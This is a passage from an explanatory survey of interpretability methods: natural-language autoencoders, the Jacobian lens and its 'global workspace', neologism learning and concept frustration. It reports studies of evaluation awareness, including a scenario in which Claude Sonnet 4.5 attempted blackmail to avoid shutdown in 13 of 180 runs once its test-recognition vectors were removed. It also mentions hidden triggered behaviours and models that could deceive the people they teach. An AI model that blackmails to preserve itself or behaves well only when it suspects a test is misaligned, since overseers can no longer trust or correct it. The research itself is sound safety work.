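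An intervention could detect whether the descriptions swap "cats" and "dogs". If they did, and a researcher changed "cats" to "dogs" in the description of a passage about dogs, the edit would push the reconstruction towards cats, the opposite of what the researcher expected. The rabbit and mouse experiment is therefore better evidence than the FVE that the NLA's descriptions are accurate.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence, because the edit didn't name the expected answer. Claude's instructions implied it would be rewarded for even numbers, and it gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and adding the resulting difference to the activation made odd answers much more common than adding a random vector did. But the setup was fragile and didn't seem to work through Claude's public interface.

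The claims that researchers most want to check are also the hardest to verify. Researchers can check a claim about a passage against the passage, but they have no known correct answer for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may infer things that aren't in the activation. For example, if an activation encodes only vodka and despair, the verbalizer might infer "Russian" and add it to the description. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

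### What FVE can't measure

When an NLA has an FVE of 0.7, the missing 30% may still be possible to put into words. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, another open model, raised its FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half. Gemma didn't change in that time, so the gain came from the NLA getting better at describing and reconstructing Gemma's activations. Some of the remaining error may be due to further shortcomings of the NLA, or to the limit of about 500 tokens on each description.

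Variance is also a poor measure of importance. Baker and colleagues found the induction circuit through a direction that explained very little of the variance. An unfamiliar concept could likewise account for a tiny share of an activation's variance and still affect the answer, or account for a large share and have little effect.

Even an FVE of 1 wouldn't show that people could understand everything in the activation. A verbalizer could in principle write out the activation's numbers as digits, which would be exact but meaningless to a reader. It could also use a familiar English phrase for a distinction that people don't make, just as it might use "cats" to mean dogs.

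Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model may have a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it. But the trigger could be an ordinary phrase, so people may easily express what the model can't put into words.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure directly what a model is ready to put into words. They calculate how a small change in an activation would, on average, affect the words the model writes at that point or later. For layer ℓ, they compute

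J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same token or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the second changes when each number in the first changes slightly. E is an average over tokens and 1,000 passages of text. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then applies the model's own output table, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

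lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales its input, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token.

For a simplified example, suppose activations have only two numbers. Raising the first by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 on average, and raising the second by 0.1 raises the score for "ant" by 0.2. The J-lens vectors are then (3, 0) for "spider" and (0, 2) for "ant". If we ignore the rescaling, an activation of (2, 0.5) scores 6 for "spider" and 1 for "ant".

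Averaging over many passages mainly keeps the link between a direction and its own word. In a question about spiders, the direction for "spider" might also make "eight" more likely, but in most other passages it wouldn't.

Researchers can also use the vectors to swap one concept for another. The activation (2, 0.5) is 0.67 times the "spider" vector plus 0.25 times the "ant" vector. Swapping the two multipliers gives (0.75, 1.33), which scores 2.25 for "spider" and 2.67 for "ant". Gurnee and colleagues did this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The top answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither "spider" nor "ant" appeared in the prompt or the answer.

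The J-lens can correct a feature label that was based on example passages. One SAE feature was active on technical passages, such as one about the Hubble constant, so a researcher might have called it "technical writing". But its top J-lens words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and it was also active on hoax science papers and on an artificial safety test. With the feature suppressed, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

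### Comparing the two methods on evaluation awareness

The lens also provides a way to check NLAs without a verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of 16 tests, the NLA's descriptions mentioned a test or benchmark in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those 10 tests, Claude never wrote that it was being tested. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate of these mentions or left it unchanged.

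Gurnee and colleagues then scored the same kind of activations by how strongly the J-lens pointed to "fictional" and "simulation" compared with unrelated words. An activation that the NLA method had flagged scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. This suggests that the awareness wasn't simply an artifact of the NLA method, although both methods might be detecting something broader, such as an artificial style of writing. The word "fictional" could also come up in a real conversation about novels.

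An intervention gives stronger evidence that the label fits. In 180 runs of a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it never attempted to. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for its good behaviour, but it still declined in the other 167 runs.

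### A small part with a large effect on words

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so combining unlimited J-lens vectors could rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be made by combining a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. They chose this limit because about 25 vectors were typically active above chance.

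The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. To measure how much of the model's representation of a particular concept lies in the J-space, the researchers asked the model to talk about that concept, recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance of the resulting concept vectors.

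They then tested which part affects what the model reports. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with an item that hadn't been among its ten most likely answers. They counted the swap as successful if the new item reached the top five.

| What the researchers swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
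| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

Also holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values reduced the 5% to zero. The rest of the vector had apparently affected the answer only by changing the J-space in later layers.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The researchers also made all the swaps the same overall size, which by a rough calculation amplified the J-space part nearly fourfold compared with the rest. The experiment therefore shows that the J-space directions have much more effect for their size, not that they have ten times the effect in an ordinary activation.

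A test on reasoning is more informative, because the model doesn't write the swapped concept. In 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, like the one about spiders, swapping the J-space part of that step changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, but only 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed. So most of this reasoning also depends on the J-space, though the rest contributes more here than when the model names a sport.

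The rest of the internal state is enough for some tasks. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, across a wide range of layers, Claude could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before, but its accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero.

### What the rest may contain

Much of what researchers have found in the 90% or more of a model's internal state outside the J-space is familiar, even though that might seem to be where its alien concepts are if the J-space is what the model is ready to say.

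Some of a language model's internal state tracks details that the model rarely needs to mention but that people can easily describe. Gurnee and colleagues compared SAE features with the J-space and found that most of the features weren't closely aligned with it. Features far outside the J-space included one for the variable in a loop that counts down, one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and one for section headings in academic papers.

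Other concepts are missing because the J-lens has only one vector per token, and their names take more than one. "Blackmail", for example, shows up only as "black". The researchers therefore built vectors for about 12,700 common words, using passages that each word would naturally continue. Replacing the new vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake* changed the answer from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors of the names' first tokens couldn't do this.

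They also trained a version that describes activations in short phrases, such as "expose his affair and". In Claude Haiku 4.5, this version explained on average 31% of the variance in rescaled activations. That figure isn't directly comparable with the J-space's 10%, but it shows that phrases can capture some of what single words miss.

The model can also hold the same information in more than one form, even when the concept is as ordinary as the length of a line. When Claude continues text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how long each line is, but no numbers appear in the J-lens. Changing any J-lens numbers in the forties to the sixties doesn't affect where it breaks the line. If someone asks for the length, numbers do appear, and the same change turns an answer of 46 into 65.

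When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's J-space and asked it for a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so it must have another representation of the language that the swap didn't change.

Small numbers may be another case. Swapping one country for another changed the answers to questions about capitals, languages and continents in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words at normal strength never worked. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model either works with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a form that doesn't line up with the number words. The circles Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models would be one such form, but nobody has shown that they explain this failure.

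All these examples show that what a model is ready to put into words differs from what people can describe. A cyclist may be unable to explain how to stay upright, although a physicist can. The J-space measures something about the model's readiness to produce words, so we can't use its boundary to find where human concepts end.

Alien concepts could still exist in the remainder, or even in the J-space. At some tokens and layers, the top J-lens words make no sense to researchers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is noise, a concept without a one-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. To find one of Pierucci and colleagues' xeno-representations, researchers would first have to account for bookkeeping, longer phrases and known numerical codes, then find a particular structure in what was left that met the three criteria. The remainder as a whole clearly affects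 behaviour, but it is a mixture, not a single representation.

### Borrowing a theory of human consciousness

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a concept from a theory of human consciousness that psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work mostly on their own, and people become conscious of something when it enters a workspace that all these processors can use. The comparison is about how the information is used, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

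Borrowing the theory was useful because it made predictions that could have failed, since the definition of the J-lens did not guarantee all of them. Gurnee and colleagues selected representations only by whether the model could put them into words, then tested other properties that the theory associates with the workspace. For example, the same swap of China for France should change the answers to many different questions, and it did. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, Claude had "orange" near the top of its J-lens words. Later layers also amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions.

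In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They also compare Claude's mistaken account of how it adds numbers to the explanations people invent for their own behaviour.

They point out several ways the fit is poor. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. Their theory predicts specialised workspace neurons, but the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model. Claude also has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its weights.

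The J-space's capacity is harder to compare with a person's, because whether it looks larger or smaller depends on what researchers count. The J-space can hold about 25 active words, while people can usually keep three or four things in mind, but several of those words may belong to one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

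In the brain, information enters the workspace through a sudden, all-or-nothing change called ignition. Dehaene and Naccache initially objected that nobody had shown this in Claude, and later versions of the study included a test. The researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of the codes for two countries. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activation settled near one country or the other. This looks like ignition, but it is not specific to the J-space, the supposed workspace, because the rest of the activation settled nearly as sharply in later layers.

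Dehaene and Naccache also proposed running tests of human consciousness on Claude, a form of signature testing. In people, deliberately avoiding a word that comes to mind seems to require conscious control, while saying it doesn't. Claude read a sentence about croissants and the Louvre and had to name either the country it described or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" from early J-space layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid France about five times as often. This difference is more specific evidence than good overall performance would be, because simply damaging the model should have harmed both tasks.

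However, the commentary isn't an independent test. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged ideas with the Anthropic researchers while writing it, and the researchers added some experiments in response. Dehaene and Naccache are also judging evidence for a theory they helped to create. All the tests came from research on human consciousness, so they were more likely to reveal similarities to people than forms of organisation that people don't have.

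The study notes that people remember even the last few moments incompletely, while a transformer's attention can retrieve internal states from anywhere earlier in the text. Claude may therefore have less need to keep information in a workspace, and the workspace's contents may change more abruptly from one token to the next.

People can also be conscious of images and movements, whereas everything in the J-space corresponds to words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this may be because language models act only by writing, but the method may also be the cause. The J-lens only has vectors for tokens, so it couldn't find a part of the workspace that doesn't correspond to tokens. Gurnee and colleagues predict that models that can generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace, but finding it would require a different lens.

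## New words for concepts that people lack

The Jacobian lens can only find concepts that have a token in the model's vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people's vocabulary is also too small, and that we need new words, or neologisms, for concepts that people and AI models don't share.

### Why existing words may not be enough

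Familiar words encourage concept projection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers described a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call the neuron's concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

They also say that a useful new word should be general enough to reuse, unlike a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, but more informative than "thing". It should combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". The learner should also be able to grasp the concept with help, as with the concepts the grandmasters studied.

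A long description in existing words can replace a missing word, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. They accept that any concept may be describable this way, so their argument is mostly about concepts that people can learn, not concepts that people cannot express. They also doubt that better models will solve the problem, because a model with superhuman abilities contains knowledge that people lack.

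### Training a word without changing the model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, in five steps:

1. They added a new token and gave it the embedding (the vector that represents a token at the model's input) of an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
2. They took 700 questions and added "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in the gap. They paired each question with answers that showed a behaviour, such as flattery, and with Gemma's ordinary answers.
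3. They adjusted the new embedding to make the first kind of answer more likely than the second, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.
4. They asked Gemma what the word meant, which they call self-verbalisation.
5. They put Gemma's definition or synonym in place of the word and measured whether the behaviour followed, which they call plug-in evaluation.

The model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the new word. To score a word or definition, they calculated how far it moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

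share of gap closed = (score − usual score) / (score of examples − usual score)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for a "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. Asking for "a statement answer" lowered the average to 7.0, which closed (42.9 − 7.0) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 86%, of the gap. A score above 100% means the model went further than the examples.

| Behaviour | New word | Definition | Best synonym |
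|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Average of all seven behaviours | 92% | 83% | 39% |

New words can control behaviour, but ordinary instructions often can too. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words on another open model, Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and plain instructions closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the word closed 69.2% and instructions closed 85.7%. The two words didn't combine well, and the child-friendly score fell to 23.4% when both were used together.

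A new word has a clearer advantage when people can't easily describe what they want. Hewitt and colleagues trained one for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time when its prompt contained five examples instead.

### Can the model define the word?

The average of 83% for definitions suggests that Gemma can explain its new words, but Gemini helped write the definitions. Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and Gemini condensed the answers into one instruction. The instruction could therefore include a behaviour that Gemma showed in its answers but never described. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", which Gemma used often in its answers.

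A definition can also pass the test by producing the behaviour in a different way. The training examples of wrong answers came from a model instructed to make factual or other serious errors, but the definition was an instruction for Gemma to give replies such as a random word or a string of characters. These replies are also wrong, which helps explain the score of 127%, but a reader of the definition would expect gibberish instead of plausible mistakes.

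Park and colleagues found that Mistral sometimes made up words, such as "mutexpoitary", when they asked it about the child-friendly word. They suggest that these were failed attempts to output the new token, which never appeared in an answer during training.

### Machine-only synonyms

Some of Gemma's synonyms looked wrong but still had the intended effect. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of a word trained on single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". They then asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", and Gemma replied with little more than a list of ingredients. Across many questions, "lack" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

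"Lack" may capture something that the obvious description misses. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, Gemma doesn't use the same clipped style when someone just asks for a single sentence.

But Gemma falsely explained the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", then listed "lack" among ten synonyms for that meaning. The new word's embedding may have influenced the invented meaning, or "lack" may have worked by luck. A person might also guess that "a lack answer" should leave things out, so researchers would need to test people before calling "lack" a machine-only synonym.

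Many of the other synonyms probably came from the word that supplied the starting embedding. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap for short answers, although that embedding had no training. A fair test of a synonym would therefore compare it with the starting word and random words.

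Even a synonym that passed might work differently from the new word. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found that machine-generated prompts activate different pathways in language models than human-written prompts do.

### When known concepts don't fit together

Researchers need examples to train a new word, so they must already be able to pick out the thing they want to name. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect that a concept is missing before anyone can name it.

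Someone who thinks the Earth is flat might describe every location by its distances from the North and South Poles, and expect one distance to grow as the other shrinks. A treasure on the equator is about 10,000 km from each pole. If it sinks halfway to the Earth's centre, both distances, measured along a sphere at that depth, shrink to about 5,000 km. The flat-earther doesn't expect these two concepts to change together in this way because they have no concept of depth.

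To find such cases in a model, Parisini and colleagues train a second model on its activations. This second model, called a concept bottleneck model, estimates a list of known concepts and then makes its decision from those estimates alone. Each known concept gets a direction in activation space, and an SAE supplies other directions without labels. Let s be the similarity of two directions, from −1 to 1. Two known concepts, a and b, are "frustrated" by an SAE feature d if

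sign of s(a, b) ≠ sign of s(a, d) · s(b, d)

In the example, a and b are the distances to the two poles, and d is depth. Suppose s(a, b) is −0.5, s(a, d) is −0.6 and s(b, d) is −0.7. The product of s(a, d) and s(b, d) is +0.42, so its sign differs from that of s(a, b), and the strength of the frustration is 0.42. The score for a pair of known concepts is the largest such value across all SAE features.

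Three arrows in a plane can all point away from one another, 120° apart, so frustration isn't a logical contradiction. But on a single line, if two arrows point in opposite directions, the third must point the same way as one of them. Frustration therefore suggests that two concepts that seem to lie on one scale need a second dimension.

The measure also has to ignore differences in activation space that don't affect the decision. Parisini and colleagues train an ordinary classifier on the same task and use it to define similarity:

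s(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu · vᵀFv), where F = average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ

Here p is the classifier's probability for one of the two possible answers, and g describes how the classifier's output changes with each number in the activation. The average covers cases where the classifier is unsure. In 50 simulations each of a flat and a round Earth, this measure gave higher frustration for the round Earth (P = 0.005). Ordinary similarity didn't distinguish them reliably (P = 0.12).

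The researchers then tried two real tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both rise with intensity. The second task was to tell gulls from terns in photographs. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts fell when the researchers added the missing one.

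The evidence is modest. Both results were only just significant (P = 0.0488), and they came from ten training runs on overlapping data, which makes P-values look stronger than they are. The researchers also knew which concepts were missing, because they had left them out on purpose. In a harder test, they would start from a high score, inspect the SAE feature responsible for it and work out what was missing. That feature might represent something ordinary, like intensity, that nobody had put on the list. It might also disappear when the researchers retrained the SAE with another seed.

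### Learning a concept through conversation

After researchers find an unfamiliar concept, people still have to learn it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the model itself could teach it. In agentic interpretability, a model holds a long conversation with a person, tracks what the person understands and adapts its explanations. One example is a hypothetical chess model that names a new concept "super_chess_37", sets puzzles on it and answers the player's questions.

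After the conversation, researchers test whether the person has learned the concept by showing them new examples and asking whether it applies to each. They then compare the person's answers with the model's own output. The concept might be a chess strategy, the firing of a particular neuron or what the model treats as a good answer. If researchers can't get the correct answers from the model, they can measure a practical result instead, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

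Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had already trained a new word for what a Gemma model rates as a good answer. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. When asked for an "extremely" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote effusively. When asked for an "extremely not" good one, it refused to give a recipe, although the training hadn't included "not". Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 over 50 "extremely" good answers and 3.2 over 50 "extremely not" good ones. A person could infer from this that Gemma gives refusals lower scores, and then try to predict its scores for new answers.

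Such a test needs a baseline. If a model approves of 80% of answers, someone who always predicts approval will be right 80% of the time, so people should make predictions both before and after the conversation. The new cases should also include some in which the concept and its usual signs don't occur together. Someone who has learned only that the model approves of flowery language will predict well unless the test includes plain answers that it also approves of.

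Kim and colleagues don't report a study with users. They note that models often can't explain their own behavior accurately and that a deceptive model could mislead the person it was teaching, so for high-stakes safety work they recommend methods that inspect a model's internals. Researchers could combine teaching and inspection by questioning a model while they alter its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery.

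Tests with people are also expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in their place during development. This is risky for unfamiliar concepts. The word "lack" worked on both Gemma and Gemini, so a model might learn another model's concept from a lesson that a person would not understand.

### Control without understanding

The main objection to new words is that people can use one to control a model without understanding the concept behind it. Much of the later research has used them for control. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) uses new tokens to give models skills, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) uses them to keep a model's users from eliciting unwanted behaviour.

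Africa and Holmes also provide the best evidence for the objection. In a pilot study on two small Qwen models, they trained words only through requests such as "Give me a ~ answer", as Hewitt and colleagues had done. In 11 of 12 combinations of model, behaviour and training method, the model then failed a test of recognising the behaviour in new answers and comparing answers consistently. So a word trained to produce a behaviour may not work as a name for it.

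They then added questions about each word to the training. For most words, larger models scored at least 93% on recognition and comparison, but they still struggled to define them. One word stood for reckless advice about extreme sports, and each model gave 90 one-word answers about its meaning. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", though it sometimes said "risky" or "careless". Gemma's answers included "understand", "lied" and "succeed", and none was about danger. OLMo's most common answers were "entity" and "object", probably because the word's embedding had started as the embedding of "thing" and stayed close to it.

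Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that new words don't ensure that an explanation is faithful to the model. They count a word as successful if it lets people communicate something useful. For example, someone who likes the model's idea of a good answer but finds such answers too long could ask for a short one and check the result. Kim and colleagues similarly treat the ability to improve a model as evidence of understanding it, but acknowledge that this may measure only the improvement.

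That standard is reasonable for someone who wants better answers, but too weak for someone monitoring a model, who needs to know what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Asking for "tiny" answers makes Gemma wrong more often, but doesn't explain why. The prediction test is a better reply to the objection, because a person can't pass it just by knowing which word to type.

Most of the words trained so far stand for familiar behaviours, such as flattery, because people chose the examples. To reach an unfamiliar concept, researchers could train a word on passages that strongly activate an unexplained SAE feature. People could discuss the word with the model, then predict which new passages activate the feature. If they succeeded, the feature would track something that people can learn. If they failed, people might be unable to learn the concept, but the model might also have explained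 it badly, or the feature might not track any single concept.
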